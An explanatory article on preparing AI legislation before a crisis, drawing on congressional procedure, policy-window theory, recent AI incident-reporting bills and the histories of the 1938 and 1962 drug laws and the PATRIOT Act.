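# Preparing AI Legislation in Advance: Ready Proposals, Policy Windows and the US Congress

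## How Congress passes a law quickly, and what makes a proposal ready

Congress passes few major laws and seldom writes one from scratch. When members agree that something has to change, they often work from text that a committee, agency, commission or outside group wrote months or years earlier. A ready proposal, which people in Washington often call "shovel-ready", is detailed enough for Congress to introduce or enact with little further drafting.

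Preparing AI legislation in advance means writing proposals for artificial intelligence laws before there are enough votes to pass them. The case for doing so rests mostly on speed. Many people in the field expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, within a few years, though definitions vary. If Congress starts drafting only after a serious accident, it may finish after the public has moved on. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026), the blogger gabsherm argues that proposals and relationships that exist before a crisis determine almost all of the resulting law's content. The blogger calls this a hypothesis and bases it on three laws that fit the claim.

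As of December 2026, members of Congress have drafted several bills on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of developers make. A new Congress under Democratic control meets in January 2027.

### From introduction to signature

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the standard path of a bill. Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce one. That member, the sponsor, usually goes first to the chamber's Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan attorneys turn policies into statutory language, and then asks colleagues to co-sponsor the bill. Once the bill has a number, the chamber refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The committee may hold a hearing, at which agencies, companies and interest groups testify. It may then hold a markup, at which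 its members vote on amendments and on whether to report the bill, meaning recommend it to the full chamber.

Most bills die in committee without a vote. Each committee receives far more bills than it can study, and its chair decides which ones get a hearing or a markup. A chair who opposes a bill or has other priorities can let it die by scheduling neither. Bills that a committee reports go on a calendar, and party leaders leave many of them there until the Congress ends.

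In the House, a bare majority can move fast because its leaders control the floor through the Rules Committee, which proposes how long members may debate each bill and which amendments they may offer. The Senate's rules set no time limit on most debates and give a simple majority no way to impose one, so opponents can delay a final vote by filibuster, which means extended debate or the threat of it. Senators can overcome a filibuster through cloture, which requires a vote of three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators. Cloture is slow even for a side that has the votes. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. Opponents can force two cloture votes, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. Final passage needs only a simple majority, but a bill with 55 supporters cannot reach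 a final vote against determined opposition.

Both chambers must then agree to identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first one sent. If it does not, the two trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, whose compromise neither chamber can amend. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and rarely succeeds. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, so in practice an AI law will need some support from both parties at this stage, whatever happens in the Senate.

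A bill also expires at the end of the two-year Congress in which its sponsor introduced it, so any AI bill introduced in 2025 or 2026 must pass by early January 2027. Its sponsor can reintroduce the same text under a new number, but the committee work starts over.

### The faster routes

Members have several ways around the slow path. The House passes most of its bills under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. The Senate's nearest equivalent is unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up or pass a bill, and it does so at once unless even one senator objects. Senators often signal their objections privately beforehand, which is called a hold. These procedures suit bills with wide support and little opposition.

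A controversial measure has a better chance inside a must-pass bill, one that Congress is almost bound to enact. The standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told House appropriators that for the 2025 act, the Armed Services Committee reported a bill of 1,008 pages by 57 votes to 1. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments with the Rules Committee. The House agreed to 338 of them, about one in four, and its bill grew to 1,484 pages. Those amendments still had to survive negotiation with the Senate. Senate rules make it easier to attach unrelated measures, since in most circumstances an amendment there need not concern the subject of the bill.

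The remaining route is the leadership bill. In an emergency, party leaders may negotiate a text with each other and the White House, then take it to the floor without waiting for a committee to report it. In the House, adopting the special rule that governs debate can also replace the bill's text.

These routes save time partly by leaving few chances to fix a draft. Members voting under suspension must accept or reject the text as written. A defense amendment may get ten minutes of debate or none, and a leadership bill may reach a vote within days. An error in the draft is therefore likely to end up in the law, so preparation affects the quality of a fast law as well as its speed.

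### Kingdon's three streams

The standard account of why Congress acts when it does comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises it, problems, proposals and politics run as three separate "streams", each at its own pace, and major change happens when they meet. Kingdon rejected the view that policymaking follows a sequence in which officials notice a problem, ask experts for options and choose the best.

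In the problem stream, officials take only a few of many possible problems seriously at any time, and their attention shifts abruptly. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm, can push a problem to the top of the list, though Kingdon thought such events rarely hold attention unless they confirm an existing worry.

Proposals develop much more slowly. Congressional staff, academics, agency planners and interest groups float ideas, criticise them and rework them, a process Kingdon called "softening". The proposals that survive would work if an agency carried them out, and their cost is acceptable. They also fit the values of specialists in the field, the public would tolerate them, and elected officials have some reason to be receptive. Many proposals shrink along the way, because a smaller version costs less and alarms fewer people.

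The politics stream covers the national mood, pressure from interest groups and, above all, the arrival of a new president or a new majority in Congress. When all three streams line up, a policy window opens, a short period in which a stuck proposal can pass. Someone still has to attach a favoured solution to the problem of the day, and Kingdon calls a person with the standing and persistence to do so a policy entrepreneur. This may be a senator, a staffer or the head of an interest group. He writes that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He also argues that a problem may hold officials' attention only once they know that a solution exists, which would mean that a prepared proposal can help to keep a window open.

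The economist Milton Friedman had made a similar point two years earlier, in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw the job of people like himself as keeping alternatives alive until the politically impossible became inevitable. The blog post *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces the passage, from pages xiii to xiv.

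Friedman and Kingdon disagree on two points relevant here, although people who argue for preparing policy in advance quote them almost interchangeably. Friedman thought that only a crisis produces real change, while Kingdon found that many windows open on a schedule. Friedman's word "inevitable" is also close to a view Kingdon set out to correct, that an idea whose time has come sweeps everything aside, because in Kingdon's account most windows close before anyone uses them.

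Kingdon's theory is also difficult to use for planning. After a law has passed, an observer can nearly always find a window, an entrepreneur and a softened proposal, but identifying them beforehand is much harder. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether researchers can turn such a flexible metaphor into something measurable.

### Windows on a schedule and windows from shocks

Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, sorted Kingdon's windows into four types. Routine political windows open with fixed procedures such as elections and budgets. Discretionary political windows depend on an individual politician's decisions. A spillover window opens when an issue is drawn into an existing debate on a related one, and a random problem window follows an accident or crisis, such as the airliner crash Kingdon gave as an example. Kingdon still insisted that the process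 as a whole was far from random, and Howlett found regular cycles in how often Canadian members of parliament raised six issues.

Congress has four scheduled, recurring openings for legislation. A new Congress brings new chairs, new priorities and an empty calendar. Many statutes have a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless Congress renews it, so an expiring law forces a decision. The defense bill comes up every year. A lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the start of the next Congress, gives retiring and defeated members a last chance to finish business. The current lame-duck session runs until early January 2027.

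Predictable and unpredictable windows call for different preparation. An advocate who wants to amend the defense bill knows roughly when the Rules Committee will ask for amendments and can plan back from that date. Nobody knows when an AI disaster will happen or what kind it will be. A rule written for a cyberattack may be of little use after a failure in a hospital, but Congress will be tempted to pass it anyway.

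### The steps of readiness

A "ready" proposal can be anything from a paragraph in a think-tank report to a bill on the calendar with a cost estimate. It helps to treat readiness as a series of steps, each settling something the previous step left open.

| Step | What its authors have settled |
|---|---|
| Idea | What the law should achieve |
| White paper | Which agency acts, with what budget and powers |
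| Section-by-section outline | What each part of the law covers |
| Bill text | The exact words, numbers and deadlines |
| Review by Legislative Counsel | Whether the words fit existing law and do what the sponsor wants |
| Sponsors from both parties | Who will ask for votes |
| Vehicle and cost estimate | How the measure reaches a vote, and what it costs |

One modest AI rule shows the difference the steps make. Developers would have to tell the government when an advanced AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. The idea is easy to agree with. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published in March 2024 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, proposed a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. It would require organisations to report "certain incidents" and leave regulations to define them, which is reasonable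 at this step.

A white paper has to specify who will do the work. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, proposed a hub for incident reports and named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, as the likely host. The proposal was modeled on systems that aviation, drug and cybersecurity regulators already run, and it included confidentiality for those who report. A follow-up brief from CSET in January 2025 listed what a mandatory report should contain, starting with the type of incident.

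Writing the outline reveals disagreements. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers the choices a drafter faces: whether reports should go to a regulator that can punish or to an agency that cannot and may therefore receive more reports, whether near misses count, how bad an event must be before reporting becomes compulsory, and who else in government may see the report. Two people who both favour "incident reporting" can disagree on all of these.

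Bill text sets specific deadlines and penalties. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, put forward in June 2026, covers only developers that the government designates. According to PolicyRisk's bill-tracking summary, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, these developers must notify the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of learning of an incident. Failure to report carries a civil penalty of up to $2 million per violation, and each further day counts as a separate violation, so a month's delay could in principle cost about $60 million. According to Rep. Moran's office, a company may file an initial report and complete it later, which makes the seven-day deadline much easier to meet.

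The same idea can also produce a different law. The U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), from the same month, would have NIST develop a voluntary programme. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* provides that the director "shall carry out a program to support the voluntary reporting" of AI flaws, which obliges the agency to run the programme but lets companies choose whether to report. The amendment also shows how provisional an introduced bill can be, since it replaces everything after the opening formula, as committees often do.

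Review by Legislative Counsel comes next and can delay a proposal by months. No House rule requires most sponsors to use the office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014) explains, but its attorneys know the existing statutes and will also advise on drafts that other people wrote. They are extremely busy. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, the House office prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills, nearly three times the 10,564 bills that members introduced. Burke, who runs the office, counted 68 attorneys in 2024, which works out to more than 750 documents each over the two years. Requests rose by a further 72 percent in the first 60 days of the following Congress. In March 2026, *FY27 Leg Branch House Appropriations Requests*, from the Bipartisan Policy Center's advocacy arm, BPC Action, still described demand as having "skyrocketed".

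When the office cannot do everything at once, the law requires it to serve conference negotiators first, then committees, then members managing a bill on the floor, and individual members last. A backbencher with a new AI bill in January 2027 will be at the back of a long queue. Burke's office has hired more attorneys and opened a "formatting only" track for sponsors who bring their own text and want no legal review. That helps outside groups with finished drafts, but nobody in the office will have checked whether those drafts work.

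Sponsors from both parties matter because passing a bill quickly takes a two-thirds vote in the House and 60 votes in the Senate. Finding them depends more on relationships than on the bill's text. Gabsherm advises spending years getting to know legislative staff, since members take cues from aides they trust before they listen to outside experts.

The last step is to pair a legislative vehicle with a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). An earlier and milder reporting bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), shows how far a proposal can get. Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced it on September 20, 2024, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The bill directed NIST to add AI weaknesses to the national vulnerability database and to study voluntary reporting.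 The House Science Committee approved it five days after its introduction. A month later, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimated that the bill would cost about $3 million over five years, with no direct spending.

The bill had text, sponsors from both parties, committee approval and a trivial cost, but it had no larger bill to carry it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Ross and Beyer proposed the voluntary programme again in 2026, this time with Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had put a reporting duty into a much broader discussion draft, which is text that lawmakers publish for comment before they introduce it. Moran believes that the duty has better bipartisan prospects in a bill of its own, PYMNTS, a business news site, reported, citing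 Reuters. A small bill attracts fewer opponents, but a large one gives more members a reason to vote for it, and nobody can say in advance which will matter more.

### Where Congress gets technical advice

Drafters need someone to explain technical matters such as what an AI "incident" looks like in practice. Committee staff do much of this work, and some of them follow one field for years. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions and writes background reports, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes and assesses new technologies. But AI is only one of hundreds of subjects CRS covers, and GAO spends most of its effort overseeing agencies.

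Congress also once had an office devoted to technology alone, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 after years of complaints that lawmakers had to rely on the executive branch for scientific advice. Representative Chuck Mosher said in the House debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The OTA produced about 750 studies and papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Many readers thought them balanced and authoritative, but critics said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, that some of its reports were biased, and that its reports took too long for the pace of legislation. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 as part of a drive to shrink its own staff, and the office closed on September 29 that year, according to the archive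 at Princeton University. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* lists around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million at the time.

The complaint that OTA was slow matters less when Congress prepares legislation in advance. A two-year study comes too late for a committee writing a bill this month, but it can be very useful to one that will write a bill in three years. Congress never repealed the law that set up OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it and filling its oversight and advisory boards. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final spending act left the money out.

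GAO has taken over part of the job. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a dedicated science and technology office with 49 analysts and plans for 140. GAO's funding is now in dispute. Its chief defended the agency's fiscal 2027 request before a Senate panel in April, according to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026). But the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28, on party lines, for a bill that would cut GAO's funding by 25 percent, to $611.9 million, Roll Call reported.

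## The drug safety laws of 1938 and 1962

The two main American drug safety laws both began as bills that had stalled in Congress before a medicine killed or injured people. In June 1938, eight months after a poisonous liquid medicine killed about a hundred people, Congress passed a food and drug bill that it had been considering for five years. In October 1962 it passed a drug bill within three months of the news about thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Sponsors had text ready both times, but the best-known part of the 1938 act was missing from the prepared bill, and the 1962 law left out most of what its sponsor had originally wanted.

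### The bill of 1933

The law then in force, the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, let the government seize adulterated or mislabelled products after they went on sale, but it did not stop a company from selling a lethal drug under an accurate label. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act's labelling rules did not cover claims to cure disease. Congress banned "false and fraudulent" claims the next year, but prosecutors then had to prove that a seller meant to deceive (Lehnhard 1973, *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*). The maker of Banbar, a weed extract that diabetics took in place of insulin, went on trial under that rule and won.

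In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Franklin Roosevelt's permission to replace the law. Officials from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Agriculture Department, did most of the drafting with the department's lawyers and three outside legal experts. One of the three, Cavers, described the work and the fight that followed in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, where he admits that he is "a biased judge". The drafters started in late March, and on June 12 Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced their bill. The chairs of both agriculture committees had already turned it down, and Copeland later confessed that he had not read all of it.

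The bill did not require companies to get a licence before selling a drug. The drafters had been told to improve the existing system, in which the FDA policed violations after they occurred. Cavers thought licensing would protect consumers much better if it could work, but he doubted that Congress would have accepted it or that the science was ready. The drafters met food and drug companies in April but did not show them a draft. Cavers came to see this as a mistake. If the drafters had circulated the text and waited until January to introduce it, they could have made some of the changes that industry later forced on them, and they would have aroused less suspicion.

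Companies and the publishers who depended on their advertising fought the bill, and lawyers for the drug trade wrote rival bills. Copeland preferred to conciliate, so the text went through four more main versions, some of which needed as many as ten committee prints. The Senate passed one in May 1935, after voting 44 to 29 to allow the FDA only one seizure of a mislabelled product unless the product was an imminent danger to health. The House passed its own version in June 1936, which left control of advertising with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) after the FTC had lobbied hard to keep it. The Senate offered to give the FDA control only over advertising that affected health, but the House refused, 190 to 70, and the bill failed when that Congress ended. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House took no action on it that year.

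### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that southern customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and in early September it began sending out 633 shipments. Nobody tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required such a test, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a history from the FDA's magazine.

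On October 11 the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa that patients were dying. The FDA learned of it three days later and sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the medicine. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had made, and patients had already drunk the rest. Counts of the dead differ. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, put the toll at 73 or more, perhaps above 90, and Lehnhard gives 107. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children. The FDA's only legal ground for seizing the medicine was the word "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Ballentine writes that the agency would have had no case if Massengill had called it a "solution".

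Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, used the deaths to call for a law requiring every medicine on sale to be safe when taken as directed. According to an FDA chronology, a Senate resolution on November 16 directed the Agriculture Department to give a full account. In the short special session that autumn, Copeland introduced a separate bill to ban the sale of any drug that experts did not generally recognise as safe, unless the secretary of agriculture found it "not unsafe for use". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller version in the House. In April 1938, the House committee reported the main food and drug bill with Chapman's text included, adding safety review before sale almost five years after the bill's introduction. The Senate passed Copeland's version without debate on May 5.

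Section 505 of the enacted law (reproduced in Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018) required a company to submit full reports of its safety tests, along with the drug's ingredients and manufacturing methods. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the secretary refused it or extended the review, to 180 days at most. Copeland's bill would have made sellers wait for an official finding, but under the act they could go ahead if the government did nothing. Anyone designing a review before sale, including a licensing system for AI models before release, has to choose between these defaults.

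Even after the deaths, the bill nearly failed because of opposition from apple growers. They feared strict limits on insecticide residue and persuaded the House committee to let companies challenge FDA regulations in any federal district court, where one adverse ruling could block a rule nationwide. The secretary of agriculture, Henry Wallace, said he would rather keep the 1906 law. The House passed the bill with that provision on June 1, and a conference committee then softened the provision. Roosevelt signed the act on June 25, 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports from Tulsa.

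| Subject | Bill of June 1933 | Act of June 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | No review before sale | Safety review before sale |
| False advertising | FDA enforces the rules | FTC enforces them, under a separate law |
| Ingredients of proprietary drugs | Full formula on the label | Active ingredients, with amounts for 19 named substances |
| Habit-forming drugs | The secretary can add to the list | Congress fixes the list, apart from derivatives |
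| Quality of food | Several official grades | One standard for each food |
| Cosmetics | Under federal control | Under federal control, except soap |

The FDA credits the public outcry over the deaths with reshaping the drug provisions and pushing the bill through Congress. Cavers gives the outcry much less weight. He saw little reason at any point to doubt that some law would pass, and he thought the public hardly noticed the bill. Consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask about the bill's progress five months after it became law.

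The dates partly support him. The Senate had passed the bill six months before Massengill shipped the elixir. The worst dispute with the House ended in March 1938, when Congress settled the advertising question in the FTC's favour, and that may have helped the bill pass as much as the deaths did. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes a common account of how regulation begins, in which a dramatic event arouses the public and politicians respond. That account fits section 505 well, but most of the rest of the act had been in the bill for years.

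### Thalidomide and Senator Kefauver's bill

The 1962 law began with a complaint about drug prices. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's Antitrust and Monopoly Subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry, FDA historian John Swann recalls in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Kefauver believed that a few large manufacturers dominated the market and that more competition would lower prices. His subcommittee calculated that prednisolone, an arthritis drug, cost 1.6 cents a tablet to make and almost 30 cents to buy. The most controversial part of his plan was a change to drug patents, according to an FDA oral history. He also wanted companies to prove that their drugs worked.

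*Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, reports that Kefauver's original bill lacked enough support in the Senate. By the summer of 1962 his colleagues had weakened it, and it looked likely to pass in a minor form or not at all.

Thalidomide was on sale in Europe but not in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had used the new-drug section of the 1938 act to refuse approval, according to another FDA history. The *Washington Post* reported her story on July 15, 1962. The drug caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, and about 20,000 Americans had taken it in loosely controlled trials, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. An FDA survey that year found that doctors had given it to 3,879 women of childbearing age, nine of whom had a malformed child. The FDA eventually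 identified 17 American cases.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on August 23. The House accepted the final text on October 4 by 347 votes to none, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > House > Vote 226*. President John Kennedy signed it on October 10, 87 days after the *Post*'s story. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the national shock rather than Kefauver's three-year investigation, and said few doctors or patients could work out what Congress had enacted. The FDA oral history concludes that there would probably have been no law without thalidomide.

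Kefauver tried and failed on the Senate floor to restore a provision to lower prices. The table of contents of the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) lists only one section on patents, "Information on patents for drugs". A little of his concern with prices survived in the requirement that labels and advertisements show a drug's established name as well as its brand name, which made it harder to sell a generic drug as something new and expensive.

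His requirement that drugs work survived as well. A company had to supply "substantial evidence" of a drug's effect, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. Congress also reversed the default of 1938, so a company had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug. Companies had to report harmful effects after a drug went on sale, and the secretary in charge of health could suspend a drug at once if it posed an imminent hazard. Researchers had to get patients' consent to experimental drugs unless they judged this not feasible or against the patient's interests.

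Requiring proof of effectiveness would have done little to prevent the harm from thalidomide. The drug was dangerous, and Kelsey had blocked it under the existing safety rule. The new controls on experimental drugs addressed the American injuries much more directly. Congress adopted the effectiveness rule in the same vote because it was already in a drug bill when members wanted to pass one.

### What the stalled bills contributed

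The disasters won votes for both laws, though the effect is clearer in 1962 than in 1938. Kefauver could not find enough support for his bill in the spring of 1962, but by late August no senator voted against it. Thalidomide also shifted the debate from the price of medicines to their safety, and the bill lost the provisions that concerned only price. A sponsor who keeps a bill ready for a crisis may therefore find that Congress passes only the parts he cared about less.

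Years of work had produced most of the law's wording and a group of people who understood it. Copeland could introduce a bill on new drugs within weeks of the elixir deaths because he had been working on drug law with FDA staff for four years. The agency's head of enforcement kept in touch with the committees throughout, and the House's legislative counsel tidied the text during the last two years. Trade lawyers also suggested changes that, in Cavers's view, made the law easier to follow and enforce.

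In 1962 the FDA could draw on 24 years of experience with the 1938 act. That act had given it no formal power to demand proof that a drug worked, but Commissioner George Larrick told a House subcommittee in 1964 that the FDA had always weighed the benefit against the danger when it judged dangerous drugs for grave diseases. The 1962 effectiveness rule therefore extended a kind of review that FDA staff already knew how to do.

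The blogger gabsherm hypothesizes that proposals from before a crisis determine almost all of the resulting law. This holds for much of both laws, but not for the 1938 act's requirement of safety review before sale. The drafters of 1933 had left out such a review as impractical, but Congress could add it to the bill they had prepared. It changed the FDA's work more than anything else in the act. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes the result as a shift from policing bad drugs to overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

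Delay also had some benefits. Cavers noticed that companies learned to tolerate provisions that had at first horrified them. He was also sure that a milder opening bill would have lost provisions too. The elixir disaster finally helped to pass the law, but Cavers thought the elixir might well have killed people even if Congress had passed the 1933 bill at once. In that case, he thought, the FDA would have had a sounder reason to seize it.

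### Did the 1962 rules slow useful drugs?

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known criticism of the 1962 law. The number of new chemical entities, drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before, fell from an average of about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 to about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) attributed a marked reduction in innovation to the cost of complying with the law, then tried to work out whether patients had gained or lost.

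Peltzman used consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay for something and what they pay, and supplemented it with experts' evaluations of drugs. He weighed the money patients no longer wasted on drugs that did not work against the benefit they lost when the rules kept effective drugs off the market. He found the loss much larger, with a net effect equal to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases.

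Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reported his other findings that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the incidence of ineffective ones, and had weakened competition, which cost consumers an extra $50 million a year in higher prices. If that is right, the law helped to raise drug prices, although it began as an effort to lower them. Milton Friedman publicised the study in *Newsweek* in January 1973.

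Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, also found that regulation was a major factor in the higher costs and risks of developing drugs, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to a history from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Development took most of a decade, up from a couple of years.

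Critics of Peltzman argued that a fall in new drugs after 1962 does not by itself show that the law caused it, since science and the industry were changing too. Economists later used Britain as a comparison to separate the causes. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on the study in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, published in the same journal. The FDA argued that no drug is truly safe unless it also works, and pointed to the thousands of older drugs it had removed or relabelled once it could ask for evidence.

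Part of the disagreement is about who should judge whether a medicine works. Reason predicted that the FDA's defenders would reject the idea that consumers can judge this for themselves, rather than produce a cost-benefit study of their own. The objection is serious because many patients who would have recovered without treatment credit whatever they took. But it does not answer the charge that good drugs arrived late. A 1977 essay from the Cato Institute complained of the policy community's "exceedingly chilly reception" of such cost-benefit studies, while conceding that there was no obvious way to decide who was right.

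The laws of 1938 and 1962 are still disputed. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper by the economist Casey Mulligan, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, which suggests that delay can do great harm in an emergency. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, from January 2026, calls the two laws "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It objects mainly to animal testing, because thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice.

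That criticism applies best to the power to require animal tests, which Congress added after the shock. The Senate approved it as an amendment on the day it passed the bill, according to a newspaper report, *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*. Kefauver, by contrast, had proposed the effectiveness rule before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. The criticism is too sweeping as a verdict on the 1938 law, because a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was lethal.

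## The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. It widened the government's powers to watch, detain and prosecute suspected terrorists. Congress moved faster than it had after either drug disaster, largely because Justice Department officials already knew which powers they wanted. It is much less clear that those powers would have stopped the attacks.

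### From draft to signature

On the afternoon of the September 11 attacks, Bush told Attorney General John Ashcroft to make sure that nothing like them could happen again. Ashcroft assigned the drafting to Viet Dinh, who ran the Justice Department's legal policy office. In *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*, Wong (2005) used congressional records and press accounts to reconstruct what happened next. Dinh asked agents and prosecutors around the country what they needed, and a lawyer who had worked on the terrorism measures that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing helped him draft the proposal.

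On September 13, two days after the attacks, the Senate attached the Combating Terrorism Act to a spending bill after about 30 minutes of debate. Senators had received the text only half an hour before the debate. According to Wong, nearly half of the act's provisions had already passed the Senate about 18 months earlier.

The Justice Department sent Congress its own draft on September 19, and Ashcroft wanted it passed within days. James Sensenbrenner, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, held a hearing on September 24 and planned a markup for the next morning. He postponed the markup after members of both parties objected. Barney Frank, a Massachusetts Democrat, said four days of joint work had already improved the bill and another week would improve it further.

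Members used the extra time to improve the draft. It would have let the attorney general detain foreigners he certified as a threat, with no deadline for charging them, and members set a limit of seven days. They dropped a proposal to let prosecutors use foreign governments' wiretaps of Americans conducted in ways the Constitution forbids. Frank had asked at the hearing for a right to sue the government for damages when its officials leaked surveillance material, and members added a version of it. The committee approved its bill unanimously.

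On October 11 the Senate passed a version closer to Ashcroft's wishes, by 96 votes to 1, without sending it through its own Judiciary Committee. The next day House leaders replaced the House Judiciary Committee's bill with a new text, brought it to the floor and allowed no amendments. Sensenbrenner later told the radio programme On the Media, in *Present at the Creation*, that the administration had disliked the House committee's civil liberties protections and had gone to Senate Democrats to weaken them. He said he had had no choice. Jerrold Nadler, whose New York district included the World Trade Center, complained that nobody had been able to read the 187-page bill. The House passed it by 337 votes to 79.

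A few leaders from both chambers settled the final version in private. The House approved it 357 to 66 on October 24, and the Senate approved it 98 to 1 the next day.

Some of the committee's work survived even though its bill was discarded. The House Judiciary Democratic Staff's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2001) compared the final text with the administration's proposal, and the final text still included the seven-day limit and Frank's right to sue. The staff had an obvious interest in advertising their side's gains, but the changes are easy to find in the law.

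### Where four of the powers came from

Three of the Act's best-known sections amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created a secret court to approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. Investigators must show the court that the target works for a foreign power, but they do not have to show that a crime has occurred, as they would for an ordinary criminal warrant.

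Roving wiretaps follow a person from phone to phone, so a suspect cannot escape surveillance by throwing a phone away. Congress had allowed them in criminal cases since 1986. After the Oklahoma City bombing, the Clinton administration asked Congress to make them easier to get. Congress left that request out of its 1996 terrorism law but granted it in 1998. Section 206 of the PATRIOT Act extended roving wiretaps to intelligence cases. Wong lists roving wiretaps and access to phone and internet companies' customer records among several items that the drafters took "off the shelf" from the 1996 debate.

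A pen register records the numbers that someone dials but not the conversation, and investigators could get an order for one just by certifying that it was relevant to a case. In July 2000 the public learned that the FBI was relying on this telephone law to run Carnivore, its internet monitoring system. Members of Congress said they would examine the issue and draft legislation, and Attorney General Janet Reno promised a public review. EPIC (2001), a privacy group, objected that the Justice Department's draft would write the FBI's disputed interpretation of the telephone law into statute before that debate had taken place.

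An email's subject line or a web address can reveal much more than a phone number does. Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, raised this problem at the House hearing. Michael Chertoff, the head of the department's Criminal Division, replied that investigators did not want subject lines and would help clarify the wording. According to a law firm's memo, Piper Marbury Rudnick & Wolfe's *Analysis of Sensenbrener-Conyers Bill* (2001), the committee's bill therefore changed the definition to exclude the contents of messages. Section 216 of the Act kept that exclusion.

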